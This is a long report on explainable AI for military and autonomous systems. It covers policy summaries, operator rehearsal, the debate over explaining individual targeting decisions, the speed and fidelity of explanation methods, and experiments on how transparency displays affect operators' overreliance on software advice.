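Some systems use reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions in a simulator and receives a numerical reward for good results. The software learns a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation. A drone's policy may cover billions of situations. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) points out that people cannot review them all, so a policy summary shows a carefully chosen few.

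The choice is the difficult part. *From Actions to Words* (2025) describes a widely known method called HIGHLIGHTS, which selects situations where a wrong action would be costly. It uses the software's own estimates, called Q-values, of the total future reward that would follow from each action. The importance of a situation s is the gap between the best and the worst:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

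where a ranges over the available actions. Near a storm, the river drone might estimate 80 for turning west, 55 for climbing and −40 for carrying on, which gives an importance of 120. In clear sky the estimates might be 80, 79 and 77, and the importance only 3. HIGHLIGHTS runs simulations and keeps the situations with the largest gaps, dropping the least important whenever a better one turns up. It adds the moments just before and after each one, so that the viewer sees a short sequence. A later version also avoids filling the summary with near-identical storms.

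Because the estimates come from training, the method can miss the failures the pilot most needs to see. If the simulator never included glare on the river, the drone may rate moments with glare as unimportant, and the summary will leave them out. The list of possible actions also affects the estimates. If it includes "switch off the engine", nearly every moment in the air looks important.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers other ways to choose what to show, including finding the situations that most influenced training. A good choice also depends on the viewer. Some people infer a system's goal and predict its actions from that, while others expect it to repeat what it did in the most similar case they have seen. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) found in simulations that a summary built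 for one way of reasoning conveyed the policy less well to a learner using another. In its study with people, participants' way of reasoning varied with the context, so a summary that works for one task may not suit the next.

Groups of machines are even harder to explain. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) warns that showing each machine's most likely plan side by side may mislead people about what the group will do. For example, two drones might split up on 80 of 100 missions, with each taking the north bank on 40 of them, and both go north on the other 20. Each drone goes north on 60 missions, so separate summaries would show both going north, which happens on only 20. The paper tested its own summaries on 20 people and its answers to users' questions on 21, with average ages of about 23 and 24. Those samples are too small to settle much about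 trained crews.

### Rehearsal

A crew can read the rules, study the tests and watch the summary without learning to predict the system. In DARPA's programme, some people formed badly wrong ideas of how a system worked and then kept them. Rehearsal can catch such errors by having operators see a situation, predict what the system will do, and then learn what it did and the reasons for any mistakes in their predictions. The ICRC recommends specific training in how decision-support software produces its outputs and where it is vulnerable, then continuing exercises in realistic settings. Scoring operators' predictions shows whether such training has worked.

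In an invented example, an instructor shows the port operator 40 recorded tracks and tells her what each object was. She predicts whether the software labelled each one correctly. The software got 30 right and 10 wrong. This share of errors is much higher than in service because the instructor wants her to practise on them. After two days of correction, she takes a second test with 40 new tracks in the same proportions.

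| | Correct predictions before training | Correct predictions after training |
|---|---|---|
| 30 tracks the software labelled correctly | 27 | 26 |
| 10 tracks the software labelled wrongly | 2 | 8 |
| All 40 tracks | 29 (72.5%) | 34 (85%) |

Before training, she scored below the 75 per cent that someone would get by answering "correct" every time. The total also doesn't show that she now foresees eight of the software's ten errors, up from two, but doubts it slightly more often when it is right.

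That extra suspicion may do more harm than the table suggests. Suppose that in service the software mislabels 10 tracks in every 1,000. At the same rates, she would foresee 8 errors instead of 2, but she would also wrongly doubt 132 correct labels instead of 99. Catching six more errors is well worth 33 more needless doubts if each doubt only means a second look, but not if it means missing a missile. The estimate also overstates how well she would do, since nobody on watch will tell her what the object really is.

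Ten errors are too few to judge one person by, so the instructor should test the whole crew. The second test must use new tracks, or crew members may only be remembering answers from the first. A comparison group that takes both tests without the training would show how much of the gain came from practice alone.

### Whether each decision needs its own explanation

Whatever her test score, the operator has learned only about the software in general. That knowledge does not provide a reason for firing at a particular object at a particular time, and people disagree about whether armed forces need one.

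The Ministry of Defence accepts in paragraph 60 of JSP 936 that individual decisions may be impossible to explain. It says, "What matters is the effectiveness and performance of these systems," and therefore relies on testing to establish the overall risk. The policy may change. The ministry's *Minutes of 11th EAP meeting* (2025) record that officials were discussing an update to its approach in December.

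Wood, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024) that explanations are most valuable to the engineers who design a system or investigate its mistakes. The soldiers who use it need to predict what it will do, which they can often do without an explanation. He compares a military AI system to a combat assault dog. Nobody can read the dog's mind, but a handler who has trained with it knows when it will do as expected and when it probably won't. An animal psychologist who understands dogs better in general would predict this one less well than its handler. Wood's own dog has six kinds of sniffing, each of which calls for a different response, and he doubts that a written guide to them would help a stranger much.

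He also thinks explanations could do harm. Buyers may treat "explainable" as a box to tick and cut back on training, or assume that a soldier trained on one system can safely operate another. He sees little hope of listing reasons in advance for a weapon that nobody will supervise, because a complete list would be too long to use and a short one would leave out situations the weapon might meet. Tight operating limits reduce that problem but don't remove it.

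The comparison with a dog is a good argument for rehearsal, but it has limits. A software update can change a whole fleet overnight, so a handler's familiarity may be out of date without her knowing. Wood's main historical case also only partly supports his argument. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people, after its crew mistook the airliner for a fighter. Wood blames poor teamwork between people and machines, and argues that opaque software was not the cause. But in the account he quotes, a poor interface was also to blame, and a better one might have given the crew information they needed at that moment.

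The ICRC argues from the law of war that the user of an autonomous weapon must be able to predict its effects with reasonable certainty, because otherwise she cannot direct it at a particular military target and limit the harm. If the weapon is so opaque that its user cannot understand, predict or explain its output, the ICRC considers it indiscriminate by nature and wants it banned. Yet she could learn most of what the ICRC expects her to understand beforehand, such as how the sensors work, what counts as a target and how the weapon might fail. This makes the ICRC's position closer to Wood's than it first appears. They would probably disagree about a weapon that its crew can predict reliably but cannot explain, since the ICRC asks for both prediction and explanation.

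No treaty settles the matter, but according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), a conference in Geneva in November agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument on autonomous weapons. It did not agree that the instrument must be legally binding. The ICRC regretted this and repeated its call to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons.

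The case for giving reasons for individual outputs is stronger when software recommends a target and a person decides. An officer advised to strike a building has to judge whether it is a military target and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that an officer who cannot see how the software reached its output cannot question it. She is then applying the law to information she cannot test. Human Rights Watch wants a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until states put safeguards in place, including explainability. It also rejects lack of time as an excuse when an army created the rush by choosing a faster method.

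A lawyer reviewing the strike could not judge it from the fact that the software is right 95 per cent of the time. But the reason for the strike is separate from the reason for the software's recommendation. If the officer has photographs of rocket launchers in the yard, she can justify her decision even if nobody can explain the recommendation. The ICRC insists that users check such outputs against all other information reasonably available, and it wants interfaces that show users how inputs led to an output. The check matters more, because a perfectly explained recommendation could still rest on an old photograph. If the officer has no other evidence, though, the reasons for the recommendation matter a great deal.

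Paragraph 60 is less convincing about unusual cases. Suppose the battery's makers test it on 10,000 tracks, of which 20 are friendly aircraft with failed transponders. If the software gets all 20 wrong and everything else right, it still scores 99.8 per cent. Reporting the 20 separately helps, but even a perfect score on them would prove little, because software that fails on one such aircraft in seven would pass 20 independent tests about 5 per cent of the time.

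Opacity also makes testing harder. Human Rights Watch notes that without an explanation of how a system gets from input to output, engineers may struggle to identify where failures could originate. Wood would agree that engineers need explanations for this purpose. The Military Aviation Authority, part of the same ministry, takes a more cautious view of testing than the one in paragraph 60. It does not regard tests as a substitute for careful development, and it tells designers to allow for anomalous behaviour and keep watching for evidence that the system is unsafe.

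A bad explanation can still be worse than none. Wood borrows an example from Rudin, in which software highlights the parts of a photograph that count as evidence for a label. The highlighted picture for "Siberian husky" looks convincing, but the one for "transverse flute" is almost the same. An operator who saw only the first would trust the software more for no good reason, whereas without an explanation she might have checked the photograph herself.

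## Producing an explanation while the event is under way

The computer in the port battery has 3 seconds to classify an object and prepare an explanation. Taking longer reduces the operator's 14 seconds, so some techniques are too slow for her, however good they are. The table shows roughly how long each technique takes for an invented classifier that uses 20 features (separate facts in its input, such as speed and angle of descent) and takes 10 milliseconds to run once. The first row applies only if the classifier is a list of rules.

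| Technique | What the operator sees | Extra model runs | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace of rules | "Line 3: descending at more than 5 degrees" | None | Under a millisecond |
| Confidence score | "Missile, 87%" | None | Under a millisecond |
| Gradient map | A picture with the most sensitive areas highlighted | One backward pass | A few hundredths of a second |
| Counterfactual | "At 7 degrees, the label would be 'aircraft'" | Ten to several hundred | 0.1 seconds to several seconds |
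| Sampled Shapley values | A bar for each feature | 2,000 | 20 seconds |
| Exact Shapley values | The same bars, without sampling error | 1,048,576 | 2.9 hours |

These times assume that the runs happen one after another. A graphics processor that handled 100 runs at once could cut the 20 seconds to 0.2 seconds, but the exact calculation would still take nearly two minutes.

### Traces and confidence scores

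A trace takes almost no extra computation because the program only has to log each rule it applies. It also loses no accuracy, as long as rules made the whole decision. Many systems, though, combine rules with other methods. If a neural network labels the object and a rule then recommends firing at anything labelled "missile", the trace will correctly record the label but not why the network chose it, which is what the operator wants to know.

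A confidence score is equally cheap, since most classifiers compute one on the way to a label. The network gives each possible label a raw score z, and a formula known as softmax turns these into shares that add up to 100 per cent:

share of label i = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₖ)]

With raw scores of 4 for missile, 2 for aircraft and 0 for drone, the shares are 86.7, 11.7 and 1.6 per cent. These tell the operator how strongly the network favours "missile" but not why. The 86.7 per cent is meaningful only if somebody has checked that labels with a share of about 87 per cent are right about 87 per cent of the time. The shares are least reliable for unfamiliar objects. A weather balloon is none of the three, but the shares must still add up to 100 per cent, and "missile" may get most of that total.

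### Gradient and relevance maps

A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly. The computer runs the network forwards to get the output, then works backwards through the layers to find the gradient for every pixel at once. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) describes the simplest display, a saliency map that shows the size of each pixel's gradient.

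Slight changes can be misleading. Suppose a fire detector's score rises steadily from 0 at 0 degrees to 1 at 60 degrees, and then stays at 1. At 90 degrees, one degree more or less makes no difference, so the gradient is zero and the map leaves out the heat that set off the alarm. A method called integrated gradients corrects this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a neutral starting point, or baseline, to the actual input:

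contribution of input i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average gradient for input i between b and x

where x is the input and b the baseline. For the detector, the gradient is 1/60 over the first two-thirds of the path and zero over the rest, which averages 1/90. Multiplied by 90 degrees, that gives a contribution of 1, the whole score. The contributions always add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline. The price is perhaps 20 to 50 gradient passes instead of one, and someone has to choose the baseline. Engineers often use a black image, and then a black drone gets no credit for being black, because xᵢ − bᵢ is zero.

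Grad-CAM, another widely used method, works on the last layers of an image network, where the network has condensed the picture into a coarse grid. It weights each feature map (a grid showing where the network detected some pattern) by its gradient and adds the maps together. The result is smoother and easier to read than a saliency map, but less precise. On a picture 224 pixels wide, a seven-by-seven grid has cells 32 pixels across, and a distant missile might fill only a corner of one cell.

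Relevance methods divide the output score among the inputs by working backwards through the network, layer by layer. If a unit scored 10, with 7 coming from one input and 3 from another, the method assigns them 7 and 3, then repeats the division until it reaches the pixels. Deep Taylor decomposition is one such method.

### Counterfactuals

The computer has to search for a counterfactual. With one reading, it can repeatedly halve the range, and ten runs, taking a tenth of a second in total, locate a threshold between 0 and 90 degrees to within a tenth of a degree. With several readings, the computer has far more changes to try, and a search that stops early may miss a smaller change than the one it found. The search may also return an impossible case, such as a jet flying at 20 metres a second, unless engineers rule such cases out.

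Counterfactuals suit an operator because they are short and the computer can check them by running the changed case. But one case can have many true counterfactuals. "At 7 degrees, the label would be 'aircraft'" and "with a transponder reply, the label would be 'aircraft'" could both be true, and the second would be much more useful to a crew that knows its equipment is missing some codes.

### Shapley values

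A Shapley value is a feature's fair share of the output, according to a rule that game theorists devised for dividing a payoff among players who have worked together. For feature i out of n features:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in the group. The term v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have their real values and the others have typical values. The first bracket is a weight based on counting every order of adding the features as equally likely, and the second is how much the output changes when feature i is added to the group.

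Suppose the missile score is 0.1 with neither the descent angle nor the missing transponder reply, 0.3 with the angle alone, 0.2 with the missing reply alone and 0.9 with both. The angle adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.7 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.45. The missing reply adds 0.1 or 0.6, so its value is 0.35. Together they account for the whole rise of 0.8, including the part that neither would have caused alone. Changing one input at a time from the neutral case would account for a rise of only 0.3.

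The calculation needs an output for every possible group of features, and each extra feature doubles the number of groups, which is why twenty features require 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, runs. *ShaplEIG* (2026) considers direct calculation feasible only for a small to moderate number of features. *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (2025) explains the usual shortcut, KernelSHAP, which runs only a sample of the groups, fits a weighted linear formula to the results, and uses the formula's coefficients as estimates of the Shapley values.

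Sampling introduces random error, which can be estimated using a simpler scheme. The computer adds the features one at a time in a random order, records how much each changes the output, and repeats the process in a new order. With 20 features, 2,000 runs are enough for about 100 orders. If a feature's contribution has a standard deviation of 0.3 between orders, its average has a standard error of 0.03, so the screen can't reliably rank a feature at 0.12 above one at 0.10. Halving the error would take four times as many runs, or 80 seconds. KernelSHAP makes the error harder to notice because it forces the contributions to add up to the right total even when the individual ones are wrong.

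The structure of some models makes exact Shapley values faster to compute. *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* (2025) computed them for one family of models in just over two seconds per case, while sampling methods took about 30 seconds with only 500 groups. Another option is to train a second network in advance to predict the Shapley values. In *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (2026), one such method, FastSHAP, took 58 seconds to train. A prediction and its explanation then took 27 milliseconds in total on powerful data-centre processors. The second network can make its own mistakes, so the faster explanations may be less faithful to the original model.

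### Measured times

Published timings for explanation methods vary so much that a buyer has to measure speed on her own equipment. LIME, for example, changes parts of the input at random and fits a simple stand-in model to the results. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026), on finding malicious circuits in chip designs, timed it at 24.4 milliseconds per explanation. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) timed it at 28.63 seconds on remote-sensing images, more than a thousand times as long. Grad-CAM took 0.12 seconds on the same images.

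The gradient method in the chip study changed one feature slightly at a time and took 0.16 milliseconds, compared with 1.10 for a version of SHAP (the family of methods based on Shapley values) built for decision trees. But the contributions it gave did not necessarily add up to the output, and the results depended on the size of the change and were only approximate near a boundary between labels. The paper suggests screening everything with the fast method and using SHAP on whatever it flags. An operator could similarly use a quick map during the watch and give the commander a fuller account afterwards.

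*XAI-on-RAN* (2025) produced explanations in the control software of a mobile-phone network, where the deadline was about 10 milliseconds. The model took 5 milliseconds and a five-step gradient method added 2.8. The total of 8.1 was within the limit. Shapley values from only 16 samples would have added an estimated 15 milliseconds, so the researchers timed them offline and kept them out of the live system.

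Some papers report the time needed to produce an explanation as a multiple of prediction time, which can make a fast explanation seem slow. If a prediction takes 20 microseconds, an explanation that takes 50 times as long is ready in a millisecond. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026), on detecting network intrusions, recommends reporting the absolute time as well.

### Selective Relevance and moving pictures

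A network that recognises an explosion in video may be responding to how the debris moves or only to how dust looks, and an ordinary map of the regions that influenced its decision does not separate the two. An operator needs to know which it was, because a network that relies on the look of dust may report an explosion whenever a lorry drives down a dry road.

Liam Hiley of Cardiff University and his co-authors proposed a first solution in *Discriminating Spatial and Temporal Relevance in Deep Taylor Decompositions* (2019). They made a relevance map for the whole clip, then repeated each frame to make a clip with no motion and mapped that too. Any relevance in a frozen clip had to come from appearance, so they subtracted it from the original map and treated the rest as motion. The method is slow because a clip of 16 frames needs 17 maps. They called it an approximation, and frozen clips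 are also unusual input for a network trained on moving ones.

The method that the team named Selective Relevance followed in *Explaining Motion Relevance for Activity Recognition in Video Deep Learning Models* (2020). It needs only one map:

1. The network classifies a short clip, and an existing method such as deep Taylor decomposition or Grad-CAM assigns relevance to each part of each frame.
2. A Sobel filter, a standard tool for finding edges in pictures, runs along the time axis of the map and measures how quickly the relevance at each point is changing.
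3. A threshold separates fast changes from slow ones.
4. The points above the threshold become a mask. Relevance inside the mask counts as motion, and the rest counts as appearance.

If a pixel's relevance is 0.7 in three successive frames, the change is zero and the filter classes the pixel as appearance. If its relevance goes from 0.1 to 0.5 to 0.9, the filter classes it as motion. However, the filter measures change in the relevance map, not movement of objects. When a drone's camera pans across a parked lorry, the lorry's relevance shifts across the frame and the filter may class it as motion.

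The extra steps should take little computation, because the filter and threshold work on an existing map and do not run the network again. DAIS, the research programme in which Cardiff, IBM and the US Army Research Laboratory developed the method, states that the method runs in real time on an edge processor (a small computer near the sensor), but gives no timings. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for TinyML Edge Devices* (2026) reports that a comparable step, simplifying an activation map, added at most about a hundredth of a millisecond, though this was not measured on the small chip the paper targets.

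In the DAIS example of an explosion, the motion map highlights the origin of the blast and parts of the leading edge of the debris cloud, while other debris appears only on the appearance map. *Explainable Multimodal Activity Recognition for Interpretable Coalition Situational Understanding* (Hiley, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to sound and called it SAVR. Hiley and colleagues argue that explanations must be compact near the front line, where resources are scarce, and that explanations matter more when one ally relies on another's software. *SAVR* (Hiley, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated the method on a real-time dashboard for monitoring events in a town. A related method, *VADR*, shows how much of a decision came from sound and how much from pictures.

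DAIS suggests that using several senses could also protect against spoofing, because an attacker would have to fake both the pictures and the sound, and make the false explanations plausible too. The argument is reasonable, but it needs to be tested against someone who is trying to deceive the system.

The programme rated the work at technology readiness level 3 to 4, on a scale from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (a system proven in operation). Levels 3 and 4 mean a proof of concept and a trial of components in a laboratory. The team tested the method on several video networks and released it as open-source software, so other laboratories can try it, but a military buyer would still have to do most of the engineering.

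A later paper, *Disentangling Where and When* (Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli, 2026), pursues the same aim differently, by searching for two masks at once, one for the pixels that matter and one for the frames. To test whether a frame matters, the method replaces it with a copy of the nearest frame it has kept, which stops the motion but leaves the appearance almost intact. The masks were about five times smaller than those of the strongest competing method, and deleting what they highlighted usually damaged the prediction more. The separation is imperfect, because the signal meant to shape one mask also influenced the other to a similar degree. The search also has to run the network repeatedly for every clip, so the method is better suited to later review than to a live feed.

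### Explaining an agent or a planner

A drone that chooses its own route makes a series of decisions, each of which takes later ones into account. A map of the camera image at the moment of the turn does not show the benefit the software predicted from turning.

Reward decomposition can supply that. Engineers train the software to estimate its future reward in separate parts instead of as a single total. In the earlier example, the river drone estimated 80 for turning west near a storm and 55 for climbing. The parts might look like this:

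| | Safety | Progress | Fuel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn west | 90 | −5 | −5 | 80 |
| Climb | 70 | 10 | −25 | 55 |

The pilot can now get an answer to "Why turn instead of climbing?" Turning scored 20 points more than climbing for safety and 20 more for fuel, which outweighed the 15 it lost for progress. The answer takes almost no time to produce because the software already computes these scores to make its choice. The scores don't show why the turn was rated safe, and if glare on the water has inflated the safety estimate, the table will look just as sensible.

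*Can We Trust Autonomous Cyber Defence for Military Systems?* (Revell, 2023) describes a British attempt to make such methods available to users. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, leads a programme on software agents that defend military networks against attacks too fast and too numerous for people to handle alone. One team built a dashboard for cyber analysts that displays the agents' actions on a diagram of the network. A step-by-step view shows the actions in order, while a post-mortem view covers a whole episode and can show, for instance, every action on one computer or every repair. The dashboard uses scenario replay, Shapley values and reward decomposition to explain why the agents acted as they did.

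The team concluded that the two views need different designs, which makes sense because an analyst following an attack wants to know the next move, while one reviewing it wants to see the pattern. If the agents make fifty moves a second, nobody will be able to follow the step-by-step view live. The team's evaluations, some of them anecdotal, also showed that analysts needed to see the context and possible remedies alongside the reasons. Revell recommends more realistic test environments, so the dashboard's value on a live military network remains unproven.

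Other parts of the project found problems that would affect any such display. One team examined the activity of an agent's neurons to find out what information it had picked up about the network, but the later neurons discarded information the agent had treated as unimportant. A second built a model that combined neural networks with logical rules. Users could question it rule by rule through a clear interface, but it was poor at identifying malicious insiders. A third studied the security risk that an attacker who collects enough explanations might be able to reconstruct the model's training data. Its best countermeasure so far increased the attacker's reconstruction error by about 33 per cent on average.

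Planning software, which searches for a sequence of actions to reach a goal, can also answer contrastive questions. If a commander asks why the plan sends fuel by the north road instead of the south road, the software can search again with the south road required and compare the results. "The south road takes 40 minutes longer" is then a true answer, provided the second search was as thorough as the first. The second search may take a fraction of a second or an hour.

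The University of Melbourne's *Explaining AI decisions* describes work for military commanders led by Miller. The Australian defence department's research arm funded the work. The team used theories of how people understand complex situations to decide which parts of a planning agent's reasoning to show. In experiments on allocating resources, people did better and trusted the agent more with these explanations than without any. The work led to a three-year project on complex maritime scenarios, where intelligence analysts need to judge the information behind a decision as well as the decision itself.

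### Checking fidelity by deletion

The most direct check on a map is to delete what it highlights. Suppose a map highlights an exhaust plume as the reason a system labelled an object a missile, with a score of 95 per cent. Testers blank out the plume and the score drops to 30 per cent. They also have to blank out a random patch of the same size, because if that lowers the score to 35 per cent, the plume mattered little more than the random patch.

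In the full version, testers delete the picture a little at a time, starting with the areas the map ranks highest, and plot the score as it falls. If the map is faithful, the score should fall steeply, leaving a small area under the curve. An insertion test starts with an empty picture and restores the highest-ranked areas first, which should make the score rise quickly if the map is faithful.

When a test deletes part of an input to check an explanation, the choice of what replaces it can decide the result. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested methods for explaining a network that classifies breast scans. Lower scores are better in their test. When they replaced deleted patches with black, five methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, about the same as random deletion at 0.355. When they used the same maps but made the network ignore the deleted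 patches altogether, the two best methods scored 0.336 and random deletion scored 0.512. Black patches probably disrupted the network so much that their position hardly mattered. The study covers a single network that was right only 57 per cent of the time, but *Back to the Baseline* (2025) also found that the ranking of methods is highly sensitive to what replaces the deleted input.

A poor map can also score well. The 2025 review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI): from inherent explainability to large language models* describes a deliberately absurd map called Fake-CAM that beat leading methods on existing measures of fidelity. Vasu and colleagues point out that maps that highlight more of the picture tend to score higher on insertion tests.

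Other recent results are better. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested LIME and KernelSHAP on fast models that make decisions from text. Both methods clearly beat a random ranking of the words in 100 cases. The scores changed when the researchers replaced words with a marker instead of removing them, but both methods still beat the random ranking. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) found that its explanations passed both deletion and insertion tests on average over 30 randomly chosen sales series, but individual series differed greatly from that average. A good average may give a commander some reassurance, but the explanation an operator gets for the one object on her screen may be an exception.

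### Randomising the model

Testers can also check a map by replacing the network's trained weights with random numbers, often layer by layer, and making the map again. This removes what the network learned in training, so a map that depended on that learning should change. If the new map still outlines the aircraft, the original was probably tracing edges in the picture. According to the 2025 review, an influential study found that many gradient-based techniques produced maps that were insensitive to this randomisation.

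*Playing the network backward* (2026) measures the change by comparing the ranking of the pixels and the local shapes in the two maps. It avoids one common measure of image similarity because structure from the input can remain after the scrambling and keep the score misleadingly high.

*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) combined deletion with randomisation to test explanations of a neural network that plans delivery routes. Altering the stop that the explanation ranked highest changed the network's decision in 47 to 52 per cent of steps. With random weights, the figure fell to between 12 and 27 per cent, so the explanations reflected something the network had learned. In about half the steps, though, altering the top-ranked stop alone did not change the decision, so a screen showing only that stop would have left out part of the reason.

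Passing this check doesn't prove that a map is right, since a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends reporting at least one randomisation check, one measure of fidelity and one of stability, together with the known failures that could apply. A buyer could sensibly require these in a contract.

### When explanations disagree

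If two methods give different reasons for the same output, the operator should at least know that the reasons are uncertain. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared SHAP and LIME on a model of credit risk. Eight of the ten most important features were the same in both, but the order differed, and the feature LIME ranked first was eleventh in SHAP. If a screen had room for only one feature, the two methods would have given entirely different explanations.

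Two methods can disagree and both be accurate about the same model, because they may measure different things. A gradient measures the effect of slightly changing a feature, while a Shapley value measures the effect of removing it. In the route-planning study, three methods did almost equally well on deletion tests but emphasised different kinds of information. Two methods can also make the same mistake if they fill gaps with the same unrealistic values, so agreement doesn't prove that they are right.

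Changing the model can also change the explanation, even when the prediction stays the same. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applied the same explanation method, SHAP, to different models that had made the same prediction. In 76.8 per cent of 93,510 comparisons, at least one of the three most important features differed, and in 8 per cent all three did. A software update to the port battery could therefore change the reasons for its labels without changing any label on the test tracks, so engineers need to repeat the fidelity checks too.

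A different kind of test compares a map with the areas an expert would look at. Cedro and Chlebus compared maps from 11 image networks with outlines of the relevant areas, which clinicians drew for the medical images. Larger networks' maps did not reliably match the outlines better, and some networks predicted well even though their maps barely overlapped the outlines. Such a map may be unfaithful, or it may correctly show that the network relies on something irrelevant, such as a mark in the corner of the scan. A deletion test on that corner can help to distinguish the two.

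Most of this checking has to happen before the system goes into service, but there is time for one check during the event. Blanking the highlighted area and running the classifier again takes about 10 milliseconds. If the label stays the same, the display can omit the highlight and show only the label. This keeps the operator from relying on a highlight that has failed the check, though it will sometimes hide a good explanation, because a missile's plume and shape may each be enough to identify it.

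## Whether explanations help operators decide, with and without time pressure

An operator can receive a faithful explanation in time and still make no better a decision. She may not read it, or she may agree with the software's advice just because it comes with reasons. Researchers test this by deliberately making some of the advice wrong and measuring two rates. The hit rate is the share of correct advice that people accept, and the correct rejection rate is the share of wrong advice that they reject. Accepting wrong advice is called overreliance, so an operator who rejects 60 per cent of wrong advice has an overreliance rate of 40 per cent.

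### Aims, reasoning and expected results

Many of these experiments use displays based on situation awareness-based agent transparency, a model that Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The model has three levels of information about the software, each adding to the one before. Level 1 covers the software's aims, level 2 its reasoning, and level 3 the results it expects and how uncertain they are.

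In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) used a display from the University of Western Australia. They asked people to send one of two uncrewed vehicles to a search area. Software called the Recommender compared the vehicles on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot them, then proposed one as Plan A. The weight of each factor varied by mission, and rain or traffic on a vehicle's route could change its scores.

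In an invented mission, speed counts for 80 per cent of the choice of vehicle. A small aircraft would take 20 minutes and a boat 24, but rain on the aircraft's route adds 6 minutes, so the Recommender correctly proposes the boat.

| Level | What the display adds | In this mission |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Aims | How much each factor counts | Travel time has the largest row in a table |
| 2. Reasoning | Which vehicle is better on each factor, and what the software took into account | "Boat better on time", with a rain symbol above the aircraft's bar |
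| 3. Expected results | What the software expects to happen | Aircraft 20 + 6 = 26 minutes, boat 24 |

Now suppose the Recommender fails to account for the rain and proposes the aircraft. The map still shows rain on the aircraft's route, but the rain symbol above the aircraft's bar is missing. An operator with all three levels can find the mistake by comparing the map with the bar. An operator with only level 1 has to work out both travel times herself.

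The model doesn't cover how to present any of this, and laboratories disagree about which information belongs at each level. Two experiments on "level 3" may therefore have tested quite different displays.

### More agreement with right advice

In the 2024 experiment, 131 students each completed 200 missions, half with level 1 alone and half with all three levels. They had up to 25 seconds for each mission, and the advice was right 75 per cent of the time.

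| | Aims only | All three levels |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Average time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload, as rated by the students (1 to 10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |

By these averages, the fuller display raised correct decisions from about 82.5 to 86.5 per cent. Both figures are above the 75 per cent a student would have scored by accepting all the advice. But the same students had chosen correctly about 83 per cent of the time in 20 practice missions without advice. Advice that came with the aims alone therefore seems to have saved them time without making them more accurate, and practice probably accounts for some of the time saved.

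Almost all the improvement came from students accepting correct advice more often. This is odd because the fuller display made the software's mistakes visible, and user studies in DARPA's programme had found that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong. One possible reason is that the Recommender also made harmless mistakes in a tenth of the missions where its advice was right, so a student who noticed a missing rain symbol still had to work out whether it mattered. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that people may not process the extra information thoroughly enough to check the advice. The students' recorded choices can't confirm this, because a student who never looked at the graph would press the same button as one who misread it.

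Researchers use two further measures to separate a person's ability to tell right advice from wrong from her general readiness to agree:

sensitivity = z(right advice accepted) − z(wrong advice accepted)

bias = −½ × [z(right advice accepted) + z(wrong advice accepted)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0, 90 per cent becomes 1.28 and 40 per cent becomes −0.25. Higher sensitivity means being better at telling good advice from bad, and a negative bias means a tendency to agree with the advice. In the experiment, average sensitivity rose from 1.81 to 2.15 and bias moved from −0.25 to −0.39, so the students became better at judging the advice and also more inclined to accept it.

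### How a better average can hide more overreliance

A buyer needs to know both how often operators accept right recommendations and how often they reject wrong ones. For example, an operator might receive 100 recommendations, 75 of them right. With a new display that gives reasons, she might accept more of the right ones but reject fewer of the wrong ones.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
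| Right advice accepted, out of 75 | 67.5 (90%) | 71.25 (95%) |
| Wrong advice rejected, out of 25 | 15 (60%) | 12.5 (50%) |
| Correct decisions | 82.5 | 83.75 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 10 | 12.5 |

With the new display, accuracy improves and sensitivity rises from 1.53 to 1.64, but the operator follows wrong advice a quarter more often.

Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful each mistake is. The new display prevents 3.75 mistaken rejections and causes 2.5 mistaken acceptances, so it does more harm than good if a mistaken acceptance is more than 1.5 times as harmful as a mistaken rejection. When the choice is between an aircraft and a boat for a routine search, the two mistakes may be about equally harmful. If the software recommends firing at an aircraft, accepting wrong advice could kill everyone on board, but rejecting right advice could let a missile through. The commander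 needs to decide how much worse one mistake is than the other before the trial, or he will be tempted to choose a ratio that suits the result.

The problem is harder to see when the software is more reliable. If 95 of the 100 recommendations were right, the same changes in her behaviour would raise her correct decisions from 88.5 to 92.75, even though she would accept half of the wrong advice instead of 40 per cent.

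### Varying the software's reliability

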